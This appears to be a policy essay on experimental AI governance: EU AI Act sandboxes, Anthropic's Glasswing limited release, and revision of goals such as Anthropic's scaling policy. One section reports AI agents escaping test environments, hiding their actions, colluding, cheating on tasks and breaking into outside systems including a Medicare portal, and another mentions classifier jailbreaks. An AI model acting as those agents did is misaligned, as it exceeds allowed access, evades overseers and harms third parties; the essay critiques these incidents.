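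The regulatory sandbox looks more like a Dutch transition experiment than anything else in current AI law, since both are small trials that people are meant to learn from. The main difference is that a transition experiment explored whether a practice could belong to a different energy system, while a sandbox usually establishes whether a product complies with existing law.

### From application to exit

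The AI Act classes software that marks school exams as high-risk. A company that builds such software does not have to enter a sandbox, and companies with lower-risk products may enter too, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out. Under *Article 58* of the Act, which the European Commission has put online, any company that meets the published criteria can apply, alone or with partners such as a school, and the national authority has three months to decide. Small firms pay nothing apart from exceptional costs. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules would also give small firms priority and let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

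The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, the plan must also cover any planned tests of the software on real pupils. Most research and testing before sale falls outside the Act, but testing in real-world conditions does not, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that calling a product a "beta" does not exempt it.

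Inside a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on safeguards for each real-world test. Article 60 of the Act, which governs such tests outside sandboxes, gives examples of possible safeguards. Participants must normally give informed consent, and a test may last six months, with an extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. The exam software would easily meet that last condition because a teacher can cross out a wrong mark, but a self-driving car would not. The amending law lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. The conditions it carries over from Article 60 do not include reversibility, presumably because nobody can undo a turn that a car has already made. Containment for these products therefore depends entirely on the other safeguards.

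The company may also need personal data, for example thousands of old exam scripts. Article 59 lets a sandbox participant reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose, something European privacy law often makes difficult. This is allowed only if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, transport or public services, and if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate. The company must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and delete them afterwards. Under the July amendment, data protection authorities must help supervise any sandbox project that uses personal data.

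Under *Article 57*, the main sandbox article (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for infringing the Act. It remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people, so a pupil who lost a university place because of a wrong mark could still claim compensation under the applicable national liability law. The authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024).

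*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the authority writes an exit report at the end, covering what the company did, the results and the lessons learned. The report is not a certificate, so the exam company would still have to go through the ordinary assessment for high-risk systems. However, the bodies that carry out the assessment must take the report into account favourably and speed up their work to a reasonable extent.

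### What is running in late 2026

The AI Act originally required national sandboxes to be working by 2 August 2026. Few countries were going to meet that deadline, and the July amendment moved it to 2 August 2027. The amendment also confirmed that several countries may run a sandbox together.

In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found only one sandbox in operation, in Spain. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans (these total 26, one short of the EU's 27 members). *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) names three challenges: the capacity of the authorities, coordination between them, and making sandboxes attractive to companies. In April 2026 Marcelin still described Spain as the most advanced country. Its sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems. In September,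 the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog said that much of the Act's testing system had been designed but was not yet operational.

Companies have little reason to hurry into a sandbox. Wider rules for testing high-risk systems outside sandboxes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, so a company can often run its own trial if it follows the conditions. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the exam company now has until 2 December 2027 to comply. But if its government opens a sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to decide on the application, the company will have only one month to test before the duties begin.

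The European Commission's AI Office may also open a sandbox for the whole Union. It would cover AI systems whose makers also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The amending law gives small and medium-sized companies priority there, but the sandbox would mainly serve big technology companies, because very few smaller companies build their own general-purpose models and none runs a platform of that size.

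The national sandboxes could also compete with each other. Participation in one country has the same legal effect everywhere in the Union, and Marcelin warns that companies might choose whichever authority is least strict. Common rules are supposed to prevent this. The Commission published a draft in December 2025, less than eight months before the original deadline.

### Sandboxes that suspend rules

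The AI Act's sandboxes keep the Act in force and remove only the fines, while other schemes relax the rules themselves. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Council Recommendation, a non-binding text addressed to governments, setting common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. It is mainly meant to cover areas where EU law does not yet provide for them, according to Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU legislation. Member states agreed on it within three months. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports the Council's statement of 4 December, which allows for temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under the Recommendation, governments should state who may enter, who is liable, how a product reaches the market afterwards, and how to stop an experiment that could cause harm.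 It also includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results.

The legal scholar Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the proposal as an attempt at "bottom-up regulatory simplification", in which officials learn from experiments which requirements they can do without. The Recommendation changes little for the exam company, because the AI Act already provides for its sandbox, but it could help a company whose product conflicts with a national rule, such as one about delivery robots on pavements.

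The UK government made a more ambitious proposal for AI in October 2025. Companies in its AI Growth Lab would test products under licence while the government temporarily suspended or changed particular regulations. Ministers mentioned health care, professional services, transport and robotics, and ruled out changes to protections such as workers' rights. They invited evidence until early January 2026, including on whether central government or individual regulators should run the lab. The proposal gave the lab no legal powers, and relaxing any rule written into statute needs legislation.

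The American state of Utah passed a law for this purpose in 2024. It created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with a company. The company may then get reduced fines or time to correct a breach, for up to twelve months with one possible extension. In 2025 the legislature extended the law to July 2027.

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with a company called Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system would work alone. This is a form of staged expansion. But even if the doctors find no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 1 in 80 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

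### Evidence from the financial sandbox

The FCA's sandbox has been running longest and has the best evidence. The FCA took in companies in cohorts and accepted 50 of the 146 that applied to the first two. In its own 2017 review, it reported that about 90% of the firms in the first cohort that finished testing were heading for a wider launch, and that at least 40% had attracted investment during or after their test. About a third had substantially changed their business model before launch. But the FCA had no comparison group and had picked roughly one applicant in three, so many of these firms might have done well anyway.

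Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche of the Bank for International Settlements addressed this problem in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020) by comparing firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms from later cohorts, and by matching participants with similar firms that never took part. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital than the others, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. The second figure is relative, so a firm with a 10% chance of finding investors in some period would have a 15% chance if it entered. The economists think that supervision gave investors more information about the firms and reduced uncertainty about the firms' regulatory position.

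The comparison with later cohorts is good because the FCA had selected those firms too. However, firms may still have applied when they were about to look for money. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the testing from the value of the FCA's approval, which investors may have treated as a mark of quality. If some of the money would otherwise have gone to rejected applicants, the industry also gained less than the participants did.

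Thomas Hellmann, Alexander Montag and Nir Vulkan studied the same sandbox and looked at firms' survival as well as their funding. Both outcomes are easy to count, but they don't show whether customers were better off or whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it saw. Marcelin cites studies in which sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty, a more relevant outcome, and a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

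There does not yet seem to be a study of this kind for an AI sandbox. The closest thing is regulators' reports on their own schemes. In 2025 the UK's medicines regulator reported on its AI Airlock, in which it worked with the makers of a few medical AI products on problems such as spotting invented content and monitoring products after sale. In December 2025 Spain's authority published compliance guidelines based on its first experience with the 12 systems. Such documents can help later companies. But the regulators chose the cases and judged the results, and nobody can tell from 12 systems whether companies in a sandbox comply better than companies outside it.

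Results from financial sandboxes are also an uncertain guide to AI. A failed payment app mostly costs its customers money, which the company can refund. Ahern points out that AI sandboxes have to deal with a much wider range of risks, from medical errors to discrimination in hiring. An authority that supervises products in all these areas needs many kinds of expertise, and it may see only a few products in each area.

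### Whether regulators learn or just relax the rules

Supporters of sandboxes argue that regulators cannot write good rules for products they have never examined closely. The AI Act adopts this argument, listing "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of sandboxes. It also requires national authorities to report regularly on the lessons learned and, where relevant, to recommend changes to the Act. These reports provide a way for lessons from sandboxes to reach policymakers, which most Dutch energy experiments lacked.

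Small firms have the most to gain from sandboxes. A large company can hire lawyers to work out whether its exam software complies, but a start-up may give up or guess, so free advice from the authority that will later enforce the law is valuable to it. The authority needs enough staff to provide this advice, however. If it can take only 12 systems at a time, as in Spain's first round, hundreds of other firms get no help, while those admitted get privileged access to the regulator and perhaps an easier time with investors. The Act requires sandboxes to keep up with demand, but governments may not hire enough staff to do so.

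Critics see sandboxes as disguised deregulation. This objection is weak against the AI Act's version, because the duties stay in force, victims can still claim damages and the authority can stop the test. It is stronger against schemes that suspend rules, especially for long periods. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let a company get a two-year waiver from federal rules and renew it for up to ten years in total. That is longer than most AI companies have existed, and a waiver of that length would be nearly as useful to a company as a permanent exemption.

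Experiments that suspend rules also tend to test only whether rules can be loosened. If a company operates without a certain rule for a year and nothing goes wrong, officials have some reason to drop the rule. They rarely invite companies to test a stricter one, because companies would not volunteer. It can then become hard to tell learning from deregulation. The process can also lead to stricter rules, as it did in Utah. The state's AI office chose mental health chatbots as its first subject, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies may do with users' information. The outcome differed because the office began with a social problem and also looked at the possible harms.

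The objection about secrecy applies to the AI Act in particular. The Commission and the national authorities' joint board can read an exit report if the company agrees, and the public can read it only if both the company and the national authority agree. A company whose software failed has a reason to refuse, so the published reports will tend to describe successes, and other firms may repeat mistakes that a regulator has already seen. However, companies have legitimate secrets, and fewer would enter if every fault became public. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short summary of every test after a year or two, including the failures, with trade secrets removed. The national reports could partly serve this purpose if authorities described the failures without naming the companies.

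### How a sandbox would do under the Dutch entry conditions

An AI Act sandbox would fail the first of the three Dutch entry conditions (a link to an official path, an important role for stakeholders and explicit learning goals). The company brings the product, and the authority checks whether it qualifies, so twelve systems in one sandbox may have nothing in common except that they are high-risk. This openness is fair to applicants and prevents officials from favouring a technology they like, but it also means that the results, taken together, do not settle any larger choice. Utah comes closer to meeting the first condition because it picks a theme first, and a European authority could do the same by announcing that one round will concentrate on schools.

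A sandbox does slightly better on the role of stakeholders. The Act encourages cooperation with standards organisations, research laboratories, certification bodies and individual researchers, but this list leaves out patients, pupils, trade unions and consumer groups. People must consent to take part in a real-world test, but consent gives them no influence over what the test measures. Pupils, for example, might care most about whether they could question a machine's mark and get an answer from a teacher. They could make this part of the test only if someone asked them before the plan was final.

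The sandbox is strongest on learning goals. Through the plan and the exit report, the company and the authority must record what they did and what resulted. Unlike the Dutch scheme, the Act also requires the bodies that later assess the product to use some of the findings. This partly avoids the pilot paradox, in which a trial succeeds but nothing around it changes. It works because the follow-up decision is narrow and already scheduled. No one has to use the report to decide broader questions, such as whether schools should buy the software at all.

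de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*, reached a similar judgement before the AI Act was final. Their report came from Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, and Open Loop, a policy programme backed by Meta, which has an interest in how governments regulate it. They compared six schemes around the world and found that sandboxes concentrated too heavily on compliance with existing laws, using Malta's sandbox as an example. They thought this was starting to change, and pointed to Colombia, where the data protection regulator used a sandbox to inform future policy. Another of their findings was a lack of arenas in which companies, governments and citizens could act together. The AI Act does not fill that gap.

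The exam software shows what a sandbox can miss. The company could establish there that its training data were adequate, that teachers could override the marks and that the system was accurate enough. Pupils could still learn to write for the software, and teachers could still lose touch with how their classes were doing. Such effects may take several years to appear, but a sandbox normally ends before the product goes on sale. The exit report also goes out of date once the supplier changes the underlying model.

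A sandbox also tests one product at a time, at the request of whoever wants to sell it. In the earlier illustration, a country was choosing between buying the best commercial AI and running a weaker public service that it could inspect. Both products might pass, which wouldn't help the country choose between them. Nobody would apply on behalf of a third option, such as smaller classes and no marking software. An education ministry could still use the sandbox to screen products for legal problems, then run and pay for its own trial of the ones that pass, in ordinary schools and with its own questions.

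## Testing the most capable AI models with limited access

A regulatory sandbox suits a product with one purpose, such as software that marks exams. A frontier model can write code, answer medical questions and operate other software, so nobody can list in advance everything a trial should cover. But a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still decide who uses it. Anthropic limited access in this way in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. It did not present the release as transition management, and the release resembles a transition experiment mainly because it was contained, since Anthropic did not need protection from the market.

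### Who got access and why

According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Defenders can use this skill to repair software, but attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to start first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this a differential access programme.

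Eleven launch partners joined Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

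Some people suspected that limiting access was a marketing exercise. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion in which commenters recalled GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI announced but held back on safety grounds.

### What people learned from it

The suspicion was mostly wrong about the model's ability to exploit flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

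It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations that had used it, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic could have settled this by scanning a randomly chosen half of the code with an older model on the same budget.

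The clearest lesson was that flaws were found faster than they could be fixed. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was also scanning open-source software and had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, the often volunteer developers who look after the code. They had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design the fixes.

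The gap was still wide in November. The figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for open-source software and include flaws found by the company's other models.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 without the outside check |
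| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a lower count of 217 fixes from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the counts differ because Garrity included only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic also includes fixes that maintainers published without replying. He adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft repair in their own software. The public record therefore covers the part of the project where repair was probably slowest.

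The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but they had checked only a sixth of the total, and the 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received from Anthropic and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and he says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

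The advice to Dutch pilot organisers to reserve money for follow-up would also have applied here. Anthropic offered up to $25 worth of scanning for every dollar it gave to open-source groups, and the work then piled up for the maintainers.

### From selected partners to general use

In its May report, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On 9 June, 18 days later, it released one, Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

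Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. They did so in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a range of harmful uses, and did not find one, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

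The Glasswing partners were trusted defenders with no reason to misuse the model, so their nine weeks of work showed what it could do for them but hardly anything about what a hostile user might get out of it. The general release also came before maintainers had fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported, which made the safeguards more important.

On 12 June the US government restricted both models under export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that hostile users could do the same. The order barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

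Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because much weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration attack. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

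### Glasswing judged as an experiment

Anthropic set itself something like a learning goal when it promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and it published its first report after 45 days. But it did not say beforehand which results would justify a general release. It required the safeguards to be strong enough, and judged for itself when they were. A hospital board commits itself to more when it writes down, before a trial starts, how many errors it will tolerate.

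Anthropic also chose the participants. Companies that can repair their own widely used software were a sensible place to start. But all eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and the volunteers who had to handle thousands of reports had little part in planning the work. They might have asked for fewer, better-checked reports.

The project did better than most pilots at publishing information. Anthropic publishes a kind of digital fingerprint for each flaw it plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details. Garrity could criticise the project so precisely only because Anthropic had made its ledger public.

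Outside control was the weakest part. The government stopped the release three days after launch with an order that took effect immediately, though there was no agreed test of how serious a bypass had to be to justify one. Since then Anthropic has promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and it is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but in October Anthropic itself still divided access to its strongest cybersecurity capabilities into three tiers.

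### When the model gets out of the test

Glasswing limited who could use the model. Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that limiting access is not enough when a model works as an agent, taking actions on computers by itself.

In late August OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the company's own systems during internal tests. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), some had escaped restricted test environments, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. In July the agents had also breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

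The Australian government disclosed another case in September. An OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) says a research model entered the portal on 18 June and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*), and he raised the case in a speech at the United Nations.

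The people who ran the portal did not know about the test and had not agreed to take part in it. Only the company's own staff had access to the research model, which is about as limited as access can be, yet the model still affected a public agency on the other side of the world. In the earlier calculation, a trial whose harm spread beyond it was much worse than a ban.

IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies blamed the incidents on small operating mistakes that had left agents with internet access, and on tasks so hard that the agents resorted to cheating. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. A company can correct a network setting, so the incidents don't prove that containment is impossible. They do suggest that an outsider should test the containment before the trial begins, and that the developer should not be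 the only one watching it.

Late disclosure is a separate problem. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. These deadlines help only once the company knows what its agents did. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that its "disclosure practices need to expand".

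### From a small trial to a billion users

Even a trial that stays contained may be a poor guide to mass use, partly because small trials easily miss rare harms, like the injuries to one user in 10,000 in the earlier example. Among a billion users, even a harm to one in a million would affect about 1,000 people.

Limited testing can also miss jailbreaks that determined users would find. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one in every 333 hours (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If members of the public then spent 10,000 hours a week trying, that rate would produce about 30 a week. Most of them will be less skilled than professional testers, so the real number should be lower, but if even one person posts a jailbreak online, others can use it.

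Some effects appear only when many people use a model at once. Suppose a maintainer can check 20 bug reports a week. One careful organisation that sends ten a week causes no trouble, but if 50 do the same, the backlog grows by 480 reports a week, even though each organisation could truthfully say that its own trial had gone well. Something like this happened to curl. According to Cornelißen, its maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public since 26 October, because of what they called an avalanche of reports from all sources.

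Expanding access in steps helps with all three problems, but only if the steps are small enough and someone measures the right things. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, then about 200, and then the general public. To address the third problem, it would have to measure the maintainers' backlog, which doesn't show up in any single user's results.

### Models that nobody can recall

The US order in June shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but such an order would not work on a model whose weights are public.

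Once a developer publishes a model's weights, classifiers on its own servers also have no effect on copies running elsewhere. If someone then finds a serious danger, the developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep the dangerous one. A staged trial of an open-weight model therefore has to be finished before the developer publishes the weights.

Public weights also weaken the case for restricting other models, because a limited-access trial does little to keep a capability from attackers who can download an equivalent. Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, makes Kimi K2.7, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same flaws that had led the government to act against Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

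### What would make it a public experiment

Staged access still provides information that no paper assessment could. A risk assessor writing in March could have predicted that Mythos Preview would find many flaws, but hardly how many the maintainers would be able to fix, how often their judgement would differ from that of the security firms, or how soon someone would get round the safeguards. People learned all this within months, some of it early enough to change what Anthropic did next.

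To serve the public as well as the developer, such a trial would need further conditions:

- Before the start, the developer and a public authority write down the questions, the results that would justify wider access, and the date of the decision.
- The authority has a say in who takes part. It includes people who will have to deal with the consequences, such as open-source maintainers, and pays for their time.
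- The trial compares the new model with an older one on the same budget, so that people can tell what the new model adds.
- Independent testers try to break the containment first, and somebody outside the company can see the agents' activity logs.
- The developer tells affected outsiders about an incident within days of discovering it, and publishes the failures as well as the successes.
- The authority can pause the trial or narrow it under rules that everyone knows in advance.
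- The weights stay unpublished until the trial is over.

A developer that accepted these conditions alone would lose time to its rivals. Anthropic asks for binding release rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and equal rules matter even more for a trial that might last six months.

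## Revising goals without abandoning them

Transition management expects people who run a long experiment to revise its aim if they find it was wrong. *More evolution than revolution* (Rotmans, Kemp and van Asselt, 2001) made "regular adjustment of goals" part of the method, to ease the conflict between long-term ambition and short-term concerns. Earlier long-range planners instead set a target decades ahead and tried to control everyone's progress towards it, which required them to know things nobody could know, such as what a solar panel would cost twenty years later.

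Ministers have less reason to set timid goals if they can correct them later. But they can also use that freedom to drop a goal when it becomes inconvenient. Anyone who applies transition management to AI needs a way to tell whether a goal was changed because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

### Changing the means and changing the aims

Transition researchers distinguish first-order learning, in which people find better means to the same aim, from second-order learning, in which they change the aim or the assumptions behind it. Suppose growers test a greenhouse that stores summer heat. Replacing a weak pump with a stronger one is first-order learning, while concluding that the country should stop growing tomatoes in January is second-order learning. Second-order learning is rarer, partly because the participants have usually built a business or a career on the original aim. The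 Dutch experiments were mostly technical, so they offered far more occasions to change the means than the aims.

In the hospital trial of AI-written discharge letters, staff might learn which instructions produce fewer errors. They might also learn that patients don't read the letters and would rather have a phone call from a nurse, but only if someone in the trial talked to patients.

Lowering a target fits neither description. A government that cuts its renewable energy target from 20% to 14% keeps the same aim but plans to achieve less of it. It may have good reasons, for example if wind farms cost more than expected. From outside, though, all these changes look alike, because a new document replaces an old one and its authors explain that they have learned something.

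### Who gets to say what people learned

Voß, Smith and Grin (2009), in *Designing long-term policy*, reviewed the Dutch experience and drew attention to the politics of learning, as well as the problems of how a policy design fits its surroundings and how the design process itself develops. They proposed seeing policy design as "a contested process of social innovation". If they are right, nobody can read the lesson of an experiment directly off its results. Participants disagree about what a trial proved, and those with the most staff, data and access to the minister have the best chance of seeing their reading adopted. Instead of attacking a target it dislikes, a company can suggest that everyone has learned the target was unrealistic.

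A defender of the method can answer that fixed goals are no safer, since governments abandon them too and often give no reason. That is true, but it helps the method only if there are rules for revision, and the soft Dutch energy goals came without any. Four questions would supply a basic test:

- Did anyone state the condition for change in advance?
- What evidence met it?
- Who decided?
- What replaced the old commitment?

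Setting the conditions for revising a goal early is valuable because people write them before they know whose interests those conditions will hurt. It also matters who decides on a revision, because people who can release themselves from a promise whenever they like have only stated an intention. Replacing a goal with one that is equally easy to check counts as a revision, but replacing it with a vaguer one is a loss, however good the reasons.

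One weakness of the test is that second-order learning comes as a surprise, and nobody can write down in advance a reason they haven't thought of yet. The condition therefore sometimes has to specify a procedure, naming who must be persuaded and what they need to see. A revision can also fail part of the test and still be wise. For example, a government might be wise to drop a foolish target even if it hadn't planned for that possibility.

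### The Dutch targets for 2020

The fourth Balkenende government, which took office in February 2007, pledged in its coalition agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 30% below their 1990 level by 2020, preferably as part of a European effort, and to get 20% of energy from renewable sources by the same year. In October 2010 the first Rutte government replaced these targets with the country's European obligations. The European Union had promised a 20% cut in emissions, and a 2009 directive required the Netherlands to reach a renewable share of 14%.

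The new government changed the targets mainly because of cost, and it saw little point in national targets above the European ones. It did not argue that the climate problem was smaller than previously thought. The 2007 agreement had stated no condition for changing the targets, unless the word "preferably" is read as one.

The European Union handled its target more carefully. In March 2007 its leaders promised a 20% cut whatever other countries did, and 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 produced no such efforts, and the Union stayed at 20%. That may have been too little, but the leaders had stated their condition in advance, and anyone could see that other countries had not met it.

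The Dutch change was made by people with the authority to make it, because an election had produced a new majority in parliament. But the state lacked evidence for the change, and this later counted against it in court. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued the government, and in December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges pointed out that the state had itself pursued a 30% cut until 2011 and had not explained why a smaller one would be responsible. Emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

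The second Rutte government set a renewable energy target of 16% by 2020 when it took office in 2012, but the Energy Agreement of 2013 postponed that goal to 2023 and returned the 2020 target to 14%. The country reached only about 11% in 2020 and made up the difference by buying part of Denmark's surplus on paper, which European rules allow.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without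 measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI adds that frameworks like this one have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so changes to it matter outside the company.

By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them within five months of that year. It publishes its reasons for each change and usually a marked-up comparison with the previous text, which makes the history unusually easy to check. Some of the changes are first-order learning. Anthropic (2026) records that in the first year the company finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. This explanation excuses the company's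 own lateness, but it is believable and others can learn from it.

A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model, from the list of threats its stricter security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft hardly affected that danger. That may be correct, but Anthropic dropped the requirement just before it would have had to meet it.

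The largest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps its reasoning. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

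In Version 2.2, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It did not claim in the 2026 text that anyone had done so, but replaced the commitment because of what it expected to happen.

The argument about competitors has force, and it resembles the reason a soft goal would not slow the frontier. But it was nearly as strong in 2023, when several companies were already racing, so it is hard to say what Anthropic had learned since. Perhaps it had hoped that governments or rivals would follow its example before the thresholds came close. By 2026 they were close, and two weeks before the rewrite the company wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of them, for speeding up AI research. This doesn't prove bad faith, since people study a rule most closely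 when it is about to apply to them. It does show why a condition for revising a goal is more credible when it was written two years earlier than when it is a reason found the same month.

The replacement requires more disclosure but restrains Anthropic less. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must submit it to outside review in certain cases. It also promises to delay development in some competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also chooses directors, but does not need the trust's agreement.

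Anthropic has also adopted a practice that the Dutch programme could have used. It says it will try not to make the safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot reach them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of old goals. One, set in February 2026, was to find ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its reward scheme for outside testers. The goal had a stated method of comparison and a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic reported in October that it had met the goal early. It assessed the result itself, but anyone can read the original goal.

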